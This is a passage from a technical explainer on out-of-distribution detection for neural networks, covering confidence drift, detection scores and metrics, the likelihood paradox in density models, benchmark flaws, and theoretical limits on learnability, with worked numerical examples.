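Scaling an input affects its features differently from replacing it with an unfamiliar one. In the two-feature example, the unfamiliar image had a logit of 0.6. Multiplying the input to a ReLU network by 10 roughly multiplies its features by 10, which raises the logit to 6 and the confidence back to 97.8%. In the theorem, the scaling factor can grow without limit, so even a very weak signal eventually outweighs the biases. Kang and colleagues' images and reviews were bounded inputs that had not been scaled up.

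Rocha and colleagues accept both results, each in its own setting. They attribute the drift to softmax outputs being bounded, normalisation limiting the values inside a network, and distant, high-dimensional inputs leaving little except the biases to determine the output. The bound on softmax does not explain low confidence, since it allows 100%. Ziomek and colleagues suggest a more specific role for dimension. In a very wide ReLU network with very many input dimensions, the neural tangent kernel barely changes until an input becomes large, so most of the space of moderate-sized inputs can be unfamiliar and still produce nearly constant outputs.

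Networks can be confident on unfamiliar images even when every pixel value is within the valid range, as the fooling images show. Hein and colleagues showed this with a much cruder method, brightening images of random noise until a network was 99.9% confident. The median brightening factor was 1.5 for a digit classifier and between 8 and 28 for three networks trained on colour photographs. Most of the brightened images had pixels above the valid maximum, so they reset those pixels to the maximum. Each network was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the corrected images.

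On their ordinary test images, the digit classifier's confidence averaged 99% for digits, 82% for handwritten letters, 65% for clothing, 49% for grey photographs and 46% for smoothed noise. Kang and colleagues would predict this order, but even the lowest figure is far above the 10% confidence of the optimal constant prediction. A network trained on CIFAR-10 did not follow the order, as it was more confident on noise (83%) than on photographs of other classes (76%).

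Drift also varies between networks trained on the same digits. Dupont's figures for clothing imply an average confidence of at least 83%, compared with 65% for Hein and colleagues' classifier. One possible reason is that Hein and colleagues penalised large weights during training, which is known to reduce overconfidence.

A model can be less confident on unfamiliar images on average and still be almost certain about some of them. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) plots the whole distribution of confidence and finds that standard models have a long tail of overconfident predictions, even on clearly unfamiliar images.

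### What layer normalisation changes

The theorem's proof requires one class's lead to keep growing along the ray. Layer normalisation stops this growth for large inputs. A ReLU network that uses batch normalisation, a related method common in image networks, is still covered by the theorem. After training, batch normalisation multiplies its inputs by fixed constants and adds fixed constants, so the network remains piecewise affine.

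With layer normalisation, confidence typically levels off along a ray, but it can do so at a high value. In a two-class network, if one class's logit lead stops growing at 5, the confidence is still 99.3%. Ziomek and colleagues' guarantee limits the size of a regression network's expected output and does not imply that a classifier's probabilities become equal.

The drift towards the constant also does not depend on layer normalisation. Kang and colleagues trained otherwise identical networks with layer normalisation, with batch normalisation and with neither, and found similar trends in all three. ViT-B/16 has layer normalisation in every block, and it was the easiest of Gupta and colleagues' three networks to fool with static.

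## How unfamiliar inputs are detected

The usual way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to pair the classifier with a second function that gives each input a score, which should be high for familiar inputs and low for unfamiliar ones. The program returns the classifier's label if the score reaches a threshold, and "no answer" if it doesn't. The scoring function and the threshold together form an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector.

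To set the threshold, a developer scores familiar inputs held out from training and picks a value at which the detector accepts most of them, usually 95%. This requires no unfamiliar inputs, which nobody can list in advance. Most detectors also leave the trained network unchanged. According to *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), they differ mainly in which of the network's intermediate outputs they use.

### FPR@95 and AUROC on ten scores

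Suppose a detector gives five handwritten digits the scores 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and five pictures of clothes the scores 0.96, 0.80, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.30.

FPR@95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. With only five digits, accepting at least 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold is 0.60. Two of the five clothing pictures score at least 0.60, so FPR@95 is 40%.

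AUROC doesn't need a threshold. It is the chance that a random digit scores higher than a random clothing picture. The five digits and five clothing pictures here make 25 pairs. The digits at 0.99 and 0.97 each score higher than all five clothing pictures, those at 0.95 and 0.90 each score higher than four, and the one at 0.60 scores higher than three. The digit scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.84.

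FPR@95 depends heavily on the few familiar inputs with the lowest scores. If the last digit had scored 0.35 instead of 0.60, the threshold would have dropped to 0.35 and FPR@95 would have doubled to 80%. AUROC would have fallen only to 0.76.

Held-out data can also turn a score into a statistical test. If 20 of 999 held-out digits score no higher than a new image, the image's p-value is (20 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.021. A rule that rejects every image with a p-value of 0.05 or less will reject at most 5% of new digits on average. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) describes this bound on false alarms. The bound holds even for a useless score, because it doesn't limit how many shoes the rule accepts.

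### Scores from the classifier's outputs

The simplest score is the softmax confidence itself:

score = largest class probability

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed a baseline that detects unfamiliar inputs using a classifier's confidence, measured as its highest softmax probability. The method assumes that confidence is lower on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, though not necessarily low. When they gave random noise to a digit classifier, its confidence averaged 91%, but most digits scored higher, so the AUROC was 0.90.

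This score fails to detect Dupont's chicken, because a confidence of 99.9% is normal for a clear digit. It can also fail to detect unfamiliar text. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network on newspaper articles to label each word's part of speech, then tested it on blogs. Its average confidence was 93%, and the AUROC was only 0.61.

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, a method that widens the gap in confidence between familiar and unfamiliar images. ODIN divides the logits by a temperature and changes each image slightly to raise the model's confidence, which tends to rise more for familiar images. In one comparison, it reduced the share of unfamiliar images mistaken for familiar ones from 34.7% to 4.3%, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images (FPR@95).

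Softmax confidence depends only on the gaps between logits, so it discards their overall level. The energy score keeps the level. For K classes with logits l₁ to l_K, it is

score = log(e^l₁ + e^l₂ + … + e^l_K)

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, call minus this number the energy, so familiar inputs should have low energy. Compare an input with logits (10, 9, 0) and another with logits (2, 1, −8). The second set is the first with 8 subtracted from each logit, so both inputs have the same softmax confidence:

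1 / (1 + e⁻¹ + e⁻¹⁰) = 73.1%

The two inputs have energy scores of 10.31 and 2.31. A threshold of 5 would accept the first and reject the second, whereas no confidence threshold can separate them. Liu and colleagues found a similar difference on real images when they gave a photograph classifier one familiar image and one photograph of a house number. The confidences were 1.0 and 0.99, but the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

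The energy score relies on familiar inputs producing larger logits. Training gives some reason to expect this, because each step pushes the correct logit up and the others down by the same total. Moving from (0, 0, 0) to (2, −1, −1), for example, raises the energy score from 1.10 to 2.09. But adding the same number to every logit does not change the training loss, so training does not directly control the overall level of the logits, which the score measures.

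Scaling up an unfamiliar input can stop the energy score from detecting it. In the two-feature example from the previous section, the familiar 8 scores 6.02 and the unfamiliar image scores 2.38, but multiplying the unfamiliar input by 10 raises its score to 6.02. On ordinary images, the energy score does not reliably improve on softmax confidence. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, found that it did worse on two transformers, and *TriScore* (2026) reports the same ranking on all five of its sets of unfamiliar images.

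With several networks trained on the same data, a detector can use their disagreement, which an earlier section defined as a part of total uncertainty:

score = −(entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the networks)

Using disagreement between networks to detect unfamiliar inputs assumes that the networks agree where they had data and differ elsewhere. Two kinds of unfamiliar input break this assumption. If every network has learned the same misleading feature, they all return the same wrong class with high confidence. If every network's output has drifted to the optimal constant prediction, they all give each digit a probability of 10%. Their disagreement is then zero, although their low confidence would have shown that the input was unfamiliar.

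Running several whole networks takes a lot of computation. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) reduces this by keeping one network and varying only its last layer. The method's AUROC on near-OOD images was 0.858, compared with 0.887 for a score based on distances between features.

### Distances between features

A network's last hidden layer turns each input into a list of numbers, its features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured how far these features lie from those of each class. Let f be the features of a new input, μ_c the average features of class c in the training data, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary around their class averages and how they vary together. The score is

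score = −(smallest value over all classes of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c))

The quantity in the inner formula is the squared Mahalanobis distance. If the features are uncorrelated, it is the sum of the squares of each feature's deviation divided by that feature's standard deviation. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 2 and another 0.5. A deviation of 2 adds (2/2)² = 1 for the first feature and (2/0.5)² = 16 for the second.

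The formula assumes that each class forms a single bell-shaped cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Lee and colleagues point out that such clouds would lead to a softmax classifier, but this does not prove that a trained softmax classifier has them. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, found that the features they tested failed a standard test for a bell shape.

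Scoring an input by its distance from the class average can fail when the class has two separate clusters. Suppose that on some feature, 7s with a crossbar have values near −3, 7s without one have values near 3, and the class average is 0. An unfamiliar image with a value of 0 gets the best possible score, although no 7 in the training data had a value near 0.

The Mahalanobis score also performs worse on near-OOD inputs, according to *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026). The paper credits Ren and colleagues with a 2021 correction, a relative score that subtracts the distance to a single cloud fitted to all the training data. This gives less weight to deviations that are not specific to any class.

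Sun and colleagues dropped the assumption about shape. They scale each feature vector to length 1 and store the vectors of the training examples. For a new input, they sort the stored vectors by distance and take the k-th:

score = −(distance to the k-th nearest training vector)

In the CIFAR-10 tests, k was 50. The image in the gap between the two kinds of 7 would get a low score because it has no close neighbours, at least after scaling by other features. The method still relies on familiar inputs having at least k training examples nearby. This fails for a rare class with 20 examples, because the 50th neighbour must come from another class, and the detector may then reject familiar inputs.

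Scaling the vectors also discards their lengths. Features of (0.2, 0) and (2, 0) both become (1, 0), so the detector cannot distinguish a weak signal from a strong one. Kang and colleagues found that features often shrink on unfamiliar inputs, so scaling removes evidence that could help detect them. Sun and colleagues nevertheless found scaling essential for good results.

Neither distance can detect an unfamiliar input when the network gives it features like those of a familiar one. The aeroplane mentioned earlier, which a cat-and-dog classifier labels a dog, may have features close to those of real dogs. A detector using any score computed from those features will then accept the aeroplane as familiar.

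### Two detectors from 2026

Newer detectors mostly refine these ideas. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, wanted more flexibility than one cloud per class without having to store every training example. Their method records the range of values that the network's internal numbers take on familiar data:

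1. Split the training examples of each class into clusters. A class with 5,000 examples gets about 70, the square root of its size.
2. For each cluster, record the lowest and highest value of every monitored number. These limits form a box.
3. For a new input, count how many of its numbers fall outside each box of a class, and keep the smallest count.
4. Average these counts over the classes, weighted by the classifier's probabilities.

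In an image network, the monitored numbers include the features of the last hidden layer. They also include summaries of earlier filters, such as the share of positions in the image where a filter's output is positive. Suppose an image gets a probability of 70% for "8" and 30% for "3". If it breaks 12 limits of the nearest "8" box and 40 of the nearest "3" box, its anomaly score is

0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 40 = 20.4

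Here, a high score indicates an unfamiliar input. The averaging helps when the classifier gives several classes similar scores, since using only the predicted class might select the wrong set of boxes.

The method assumes that unfamiliar inputs push some of the model's internal numbers beyond their usual limits, so it can miss an unusual combination of ordinary values. For example, if two numbers always rise and fall together between 0 and 1 in the training data, an input that makes one 0 and the other 1 breaks the pattern but stays within the usual limits.

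Including more of the earlier layers improved detection of far-OOD images but worsened near-OOD detection on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Yahiaoui and colleagues explain that near-OOD images have much the same edges and textures as the training images, so limits on those features mostly add noise.

Shin and Kim designed their detector, PLUS, for near-OOD images. It starts with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild each image's feature vector from at most 32 of 6,144 directions. For each class, PLUS selects the 16 directions that are most active on that class's training images. It then calculates an image's squared Mahalanobis distance z from the average of its predicted class, using only that class's 16 directions and covariance.

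PLUS combines z with the score of an existing detector, turned round if necessary so that high values mean unfamiliar. Both are first expressed as standard deviations above their average on familiar images:

combined score = existing score + 0.5 × z

If an image is 1 standard deviation above average on the existing score and 4 on z, its combined score is 3. A handwritten "B" might look ordinary among digits overall but still be an odd "8", and z should detect this. Shin and Kim tested the combination with 18 detectors on seven networks, and it raised the near-OOD AUROC in all 126 cases. Using 16 random directions gave essentially no improvement, so the choice of directions mattered.

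Detection with z is weak on images of plain texture. These images contain no object, and on the transformers they deviated little along the 16 directions of the predicted class. Because z would not detect an input that differs only in the discarded directions, there is also reason to keep the existing score.

### Isolation forests for tables

For data in a table, such as the sizes and prices of homes, there is often no neural network to supply features. An isolation forest doesn't need one because it works on the columns directly. Each of its trees splits the data at a random value between the lowest and highest in a randomly chosen column, and repeats this until the points are separated. An outlier should take few splits to isolate. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* (Diers and Pigorsch, 2022) applies the method to image classifiers by treating the softmax probabilities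 as the columns of a table.

The usual formula converts the number of splits into a score between 0 and 1, where high values mean unusual:

score = 2^(−average number of splits / c)

In this formula, c is the average number of splits for a data set of that size. For the six homes in the earlier section, c is 2.9. The 110 m² home takes 3.33 splits on average to isolate and scores 0.45. The 200 m² home, at the edge of the data, takes 2.28 and scores 0.58.

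The method assumes that the outliers are in the data when the trees are built. If the 2,000 m² palace is a seventh row in the table, the first random split has a 92% chance of falling between 200 and 2,000 and isolating it, and its score is 0.79. If the trees are built from only the six ordinary homes, every split lies between 50 and 200, so the palace follows the same branches as the 200 m² home and gets the same score, 0.58. A regression tree gives both homes the same price for the same reason.

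### Density models and the likelihood paradox

A density model estimates how probable an input is under the training distribution. It learns from the inputs without using labels. In the simplest case, a developer could fit a bell curve to the six sizes, with an average of 125 and a standard deviation of about 51. The palace lies almost 37 standard deviations above the average, so its density is practically zero and the detector rejects it.

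Images need a more flexible model. A normalising flow converts an image x into an equally long list of numbers z through steps that it can reverse exactly. Training makes the z values of familiar images look like independent draws from a standard bell curve. The model then calculates

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(∂z/∂x)|

The second term corrects for how much the conversion stretches or squeezes the space around x. For the bell curve over house sizes, z is (size − 125)/51, and the correction is −log 51 for every size.

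Rejecting inputs with a low likelihood p(x), which researchers had recommended since the 1990s, can fail badly. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained a flow on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. In bits per dimension, where lower means more probable, CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. Going by these averages, the model assigns a house number about 2³³⁰⁰ times the probability of a photograph of the kind it was trained on.

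A flow trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave digits a higher likelihood than clothing. Two other types of density model did the same, and averaging five flows made almost no difference. The effect is not symmetric, though, since a flow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than house numbers.

Part of the explanation applies even to a perfect density model. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and you flip it 1,000 times. The most probable sequence is 1,000 heads, with a probability of 2⁻¹⁵². Any particular sequence with 100 tails has a probability of only 2⁻⁴⁶⁹, but there are so many sequences with about 100 tails that one of them almost always occurs. Statisticians call these sequences the typical set. A detector that rejects improbable sequences would accept 1,000 heads, even though that result is strong evidence of a different coin. *Machine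 Learning* (2025), a review, applies the same reasoning to density models, where familiar inputs usually have densities some way below the peak and an unfamiliar input can have a density closer to it.

For images, the counterpart of 1,000 heads is a picture of a single constant colour. Nalisnick and colleagues found that such images had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension. Images of house numbers are closer to this extreme than photographs of animals. Their pixels have about the same averages as those in CIFAR-10 but vary less, so in a sense they lie inside the training distribution. Making images greyer raised their likelihood further.

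Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from an equation that states the condition exactly. Let P be the familiar distribution, Q the unfamiliar one and p the model. Then

average log p on P − average log p on Q = D(Q, p) − D(P, p) + H(Q) − H(P)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the model fits a distribution, and H is entropy, which is higher for more varied, complex data. Detection works only if the left side is positive. For the coin, D(P, p) is 0 because the model fits the familiar data perfectly, D(Q, p) is 152 bits, H(Q) is 0 and H(P) is 469 bits. The left side is therefore −317 bits, which means the model gives the unfamiliar sequence a higher likelihood than it typically gives familiar ones. When the familiar data are much more complex than the unfamiliar data, a good fit is not enough for detection.

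Model imperfections also matter. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) cites the explanation that flows give more weight to low-level pixel statistics than to image content. Neighbouring pixels in a smooth image are easy to predict from each other, whatever the image shows.

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists five families of corrections to the likelihood score that researchers have tried. One subtracts the log-likelihood under a second model that captures mainly background, which gives a likelihood ratio. Another adjusts for how simple an image is, using its compressed file size. A typicality test rejects an input if its likelihood is too far above or below the training average.

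Kim and Yoon compared such corrections using another type of flow. The table gives the AUROC, with the training set named first in each column.

| Score | CIFAR-10, SVHN | SVHN, CIFAR-10 | Clothing, digits | Digits, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Corrected for compressed size | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| Typicality | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.09 |
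| Kim and Yoon's method | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Similarity alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

An AUROC of 0.03 is far worse than guessing, but reversing the score to correct it would make detection fail in the second column. Two of the three older corrections fix the result in the first column but make detection fail in the last. Plain likelihood works fairly well with this flow for clothing against digits, where Nalisnick and colleagues' flow had failed, so the paradox depends on the model as well as the data.

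Kim and Yoon's own method adds random noise to every image before the flow calculates its likelihood. A separate, pretrained network compares the image with the training images, and the less similar it is to its closest match, the stronger the noise. Noise raises entropy, so unfamiliar images no longer gain likelihood from being simple. The method worked just as well when the flow received only the noise, because on these pairs the similarity that sets the noise level does at least as well on its own (last row of the table). The flow did help in other tests. In a simulation with deliberately unreliable similarities, it raised the AUROC from about 0.76 to around 0.8. On digits corrupted in 15 ways, the full method matched or beat similarity alone where the corruption clearly changed the images' entropy.

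### A detector also answers for every input

A detector also returns a score for every input its network can read. Its class averages, boxes, stored vectors and threshold all come from familiar data, so its scores for unfamiliar inputs may be unreliable.

A detector, like a classifier, can be confidently wrong. For example, a normalizing flow trained on photographs of animals and vehicles rates a blank image as more familiar than any of those photographs. A developer could add a second detector to check whether an input is suitable for the first, but the second would also return a score for every input, so it would need checking too.

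Adding a detector still helps if it fails on different inputs from the classifier. The detector in the ten-score example cuts the share of clothing pictures that get a digit label from 100% to 40%. The benefit is smallest when the detector and classifier fail on the same inputs, as they do when the detector relies on features that the classifier learned. A separately trained density model doesn't depend on those features, but it tends to accept unfamiliar images that are simple.

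The 95% acceptance rate applies only to familiar inputs. To learn how the detector handles unfamiliar ones, a developer has to test it on examples that someone thought to collect.

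## How well detection works and what limits it

A detector's benchmark score depends heavily on which unfamiliar images the test uses. In September 2026, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* reported results for 21 detectors applied to EVA02-L, a large ImageNet classifier, on 11 popular test sets. Even with the best detector for each set, FPR@95 ranged from 1.2% on photographs of plants to 48.2% on a set derived from ImageNet.

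### Errors in the tests

Part of that spread comes from mistakes in the test sets. If a supposedly unfamiliar photograph contains an object from one of the network's classes, the detector is right to accept it, but this counts as a failure. Researchers building another test set, NINCO, drew 400 images from each of the 11 sets and removed those containing ImageNet objects. From one set, only 151 of the 400 remained. EVA02-L's average FPR@95 was 12.2% on the cleaned samples, compared with 22.6% on the full sets. On a set of plant and animal species, it fell from 40.2% to 15.1%.

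Detectors do not always score better on cleaner tests, though. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* also introduces a carefully checked test set on which they do much worse. It draws on 2,597 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which a recent relabelling project could not assign to any of the 1,000 classes. Annotators examined these using reverse image search and descriptions written by a language model. They kept 655 images showing an object that they could name and that belonged to no ImageNet class. One shows a Denison barb, an aquarium fish, which ImageNet had labelled an electric ray.

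Across eight supervised classifiers and 21 detectors, the best FPR@95 on these images was 64.4%. With a ResNet-50, even the best detector accepted 80.2% of them. The sample of 655 images leaves a margin of error of up to 3.9 percentage points, far too small to explain the gap from the older sets. But these images are hard by construction, since they are close look-alikes that had already got past the people who checked ImageNet's labels. A detector would probably do better on a random stream of unfamiliar photographs.

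A network's features may contain more information than its detector uses. Vision-language models, which learn to match images with text, can compare a photograph with any list of names. One such model, SigLIP2-g, had an FPR@95 of 71.8% when it used only the names of ImageNet's classes. Adding about 19,600 names of similar things, generated by a language model, reduced this to 51.3%. Adding the correct names of the unfamiliar objects reduced it to 6.0%. Nobody would have those names in advance, but the result shows that the model's features already distinguished most of the unfamiliar images from ImageNet's classes.

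Some tests make a different mistake by treating a class as unfamiliar when it was part of the training data. *Decodable but Not Detectable*, from July 2026, describes a detector for scanned documents with an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance. The test treated memos as unfamiliar, but the network had trained on memos, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. Retraining without memos raised the AUROC to 0.911.

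The paper turns this into a check for leaks. The check flags a test if a classifier trained on inputs labeled familiar or unfamiliar separates the two groups almost perfectly while ordinary detectors do poorly. It found 18 of 20 planted leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean tests. On 24 standard pairings of networks and image datasets, it raised one alarm, for a pairing that is hard but has no leak. The memo result is therefore a warning about building new near-OOD tests and gives no reason to discard the standard ones.

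### Most alarms are false when unfamiliar inputs are rare

Suppose a classifier receives 100,000 photographs, of which 100 show none of its classes. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar photographs rejects the other 5%, which here means 4,995 false alarms. At an FPR@95 of 64.4%, the detector also accepts about 64 of the 100 unfamiliar photographs and catches the other 36. About one in 140 of the 5,031 alarms is therefore an unfamiliar photograph.

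A much better detector hardly changes that workload. With an FPR@95 of 1.2%, it would catch 99 of the 100 unfamiliar photographs but still raise 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. The number of false alarms depends on the threshold, which here accepts 95% of familiar photographs. A threshold that accepts 99.9% would cut false alarms to about 100, but it would also let more unfamiliar photographs through, and FPR@95 does not measure how many.

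The weaker detector's alarms are correct far more often when unfamiliar inputs are common. If half of the 100,000 photographs were unfamiliar, 88% of its alarms would be correct. A developer therefore needs at least a rough estimate of how often unfamiliar inputs will occur to judge from a benchmark figure how useful the alarms will be.

### A detector has to suit its network

Researchers have often assumed that detectors work better on more accurate classifiers. Krumpl and colleagues tested this in January 2026 with 56 versions of ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet with different methods. They ran 21 detectors on each version, using eight sets of unfamiliar images.

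Among versions of ResNet-50 with accuracy up to the original's 76.2%, the more accurate ones detected unfamiliar images better, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Most versions below that level came from adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images and lowers accuracy. Above that level, the correlation was −0.08, which is too weak to suggest that higher accuracy harms detection much, but developers have no reason to expect it to help.

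The kind of unfamiliar image explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The combination of network and detector explained another 21%, far more than either the network or the detector alone. SCALE, which rescales a network's features before computing an energy score, had the best average rank across the 56 versions, but that rank was only 5.15, so other detectors often outperformed it.

SCALE's performance also varied widely between networks in the *Fi-ImageNet-1k* tests. It accepted 70.8% of the unfamiliar images with one transformer, which was close to the best result for that network. With another transformer it accepted 93.7%, while the best detector accepted 73.3%. Krumpl and colleagues found that several detectors, including SCALE, worked best or nearly best on the original ResNet-50, which researchers usually use to develop and test new methods. Newer training methods change the patterns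 of activity that these detectors rely on.

### Near-chance results on materials

Detectors do even worse on some networks outside image classification. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested 15 detectors on networks that predict properties of crystalline materials, such as refractive index and stiffness. They divided each dataset by chemistry or crystal structure, trained the networks on the larger group, and treated the smaller one as unfamiliar. For example, they might train a network on materials other than nitrides and then give it nitrides. Combining five prediction tasks, four network designs and 15 ways of dividing the data gave 264 usable settings.

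The best detector had an average AUROC of 0.531, and the median for every detector was within 0.01 of 0.5, the score for guessing. To find out why, Yu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the same features, using labels that showed which materials were unfamiliar. A real detector would not have these labels, but training with them shows whether the features contain anything useful for detection.

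For refractive index and shear stiffness, the labelled classifiers averaged an AUROC of 0.60 and came close to 1 in some settings. The features contained some information that the detectors missed, although the best detector averaged only 0.03 to 0.04 lower than the classifiers. For the other three properties, including resistance to compression, even the labelled classifiers did no better than chance.

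Yu and colleagues suggest that this depends on the information each prediction requires. Refractive index depends strongly on a material's composition, so training a network to predict it encourages the network to preserve information about composition. A network can predict resistance to compression from coarser quantities, such as density and average bond stiffness, and may discard the details that make a nitride recognisable. The groups often differed substantially in composition, but the features passed to the detector no longer reflected that difference.

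### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues found similar failures in image classifiers in 2025, and they argue that refining the detection scores cannot fix the method. A classifier learns whatever separates its own classes, so a detector built on it can measure whether an input's features are unusual or whether the choice of label is in doubt, but not whether the input came from a different distribution.

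Feature distance can fail to detect unfamiliar inputs. One network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks classified 95% of familiar images correctly, but its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, because training had never required it to tell the two apart. The Mahalanobis score, which is based on feature distance, had an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

Distance can also mislead even when the features contain the right information, because it includes differences in directions irrelevant to the task. Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images themselves to find the most useful directions for each test set. Using only those directions raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one set made detection worse on others, so a developer could not choose them without knowing what kind of unfamiliar input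 to expect.

Uncertainty is an unreliable measure of unfamiliarity because a model can be uncertain about familiar inputs and certain about unfamiliar ones. ImageNet photographs that contain several objects are familiar but get uncertain labels, as an earlier section described. Pictures of striped textures are unfamiliar, yet ImageNet classifiers were as certain about them as about ordinary photographs, and every uncertainty score did about as well as guessing at telling the two apart.

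The same thing can happen with text. A language network trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another was 96.3% accurate, but screening by uncertainty scores accepted more than 92% of the examples from two other datasets. One of those datasets uses the same three labels as the training data, so accepting its examples may be right. The other is for a different task, so accepting its examples is a clear failure.

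Li and colleagues also tested common remedies:

- **Larger models.** They trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images to estimate the best possible detection. Even for a very large network trained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was more than 5 points short of perfect on a near-OOD set, and real detectors were further behind. A nonlinear classifier might extract more, so the 5 points are an estimate and not a strict limit.
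- **Outlier data.** They trained a CIFAR-10 network to be uncertain on a collection of other images. It became better at detecting most sets of new classes, but not MNIST digits. Its accuracy on shifted images of familiar classes fell by over 10%.
- **An extra class.** They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters or mice, which are more closely related to the familiar classes.

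The argument about what these scores measure is convincing, but the scores can still be useful because users often care more about whether a label is right than where the input came from. For example, if a familiar kind of photograph contains both a dog and a sofa, doubt about the label is a good reason to check it. In Krumpl and colleagues' tests, softmax confidence ranked correctly classified images above misclassified ones with an AUROC of 0.85.

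This defence does not apply to the striped textures. The network confidently mislabels them, so the score also fails to detect errors.

### Why no detector works for every unfamiliar distribution

Some limits would remain even if a detector had perfect features. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends a 2022 conference paper on when an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone.

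In their setting, the algorithm receives n labelled examples from the familiar distribution and none from the unfamiliar one. It produces a rule that either classifies an input or rejects it. The test then mixes familiar and unfamiliar inputs in an unknown proportion. Detection is learnable for a given collection of familiar and unfamiliar distributions if a single algorithm satisfies

average error of its rule − lowest error of any available rule ≤ ε(n)

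for every pair in the collection, where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows.

Detection is not learnable if the collection includes every possible pair, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose one blurry image makes up 10% of familiar inputs and 30% of unfamiliar ones. If 1% of all inputs are unfamiliar, a copy of this image is almost certainly familiar, and the best rule accepts it. If half of all inputs are unfamiliar, the image is three times as likely to be unfamiliar as familiar, and the best rule rejects it. The training data contain only familiar inputs, so a detector can't learn from them which case applies.

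Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, an algorithm needs further assumptions to tell them apart. If an unknown half of a million possible inputs are familiar, and the algorithm has seen 1,000 of those, it has no basis for sorting the other 999,000. A rule that accepts only the inputs it has seen will reject 99.8% of the familiar ones, and a rule that accepts everything will detect no unfamiliar ones. With a finite number of inputs, the algorithm could eventually see nearly all the familiar ones, but no list of examples can cover inputs that vary continuously.

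Fang and colleagues proved this second impossibility for rules of limited complexity, such as networks of a fixed size. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that neither lifting the limit on complexity nor allowing some distributions to need far more training examples than others overcomes it. If a share α of the inputs is unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee an average error below α(1 − α) for every non-overlapping pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions. When α is 10%, this bound is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error from accepting every input.

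Detection becomes learnable when something is known about the unfamiliar inputs in advance. The simplest case is a known minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, for which Garov and Chaudhuri's algorithm accepts everything within that distance of a training example. Suppose a developer of the house-price model knows that every unfamiliar size differs by more than 40 m² from every familiar one. With the six homes from earlier, the algorithm accepts sizes from 10 to 240 m² and rejects both the palace and the size of −5 m². It may wrongly reject a familiar home of 250 m², but such mistakes become rarer as the training data grows.

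Other assumptions can replace the known distance, such as a limit on how abruptly the probability density of either distribution can change. If the two distributions do not overlap, this limit leaves little probability close to the boundary between them. A fixed upper bound on the number of examples needed also requires the familiar inputs to lie within a region of known size.

Fang and colleagues give a different condition for the case where inputs are bounded and only finitely many familiar distributions are possible. In that case, detection is learnable exactly when, for each familiar distribution, some available rule comes as close as desired to the lowest error on familiar inputs and on all the unfamiliar distributions that might accompany it. They also show that, for ordinary fully connected networks and non-overlapping distributions, detection is learnable only if the number of possible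 inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images of MNIST's size, so meeting it gives no practical assurance.

These theorems concern the worst case, so they are compatible with an FPR@95 of 1.2% on photographs of plants. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks happen to have favourable properties, such as a clear separation between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Familiar data alone cannot confirm this. The separation must also carry over to whatever the detector measures, and it did not carry over to the features of the network that had never learned to tell cats from dogs.

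### Flagging unfamiliar inputs or wrong answers

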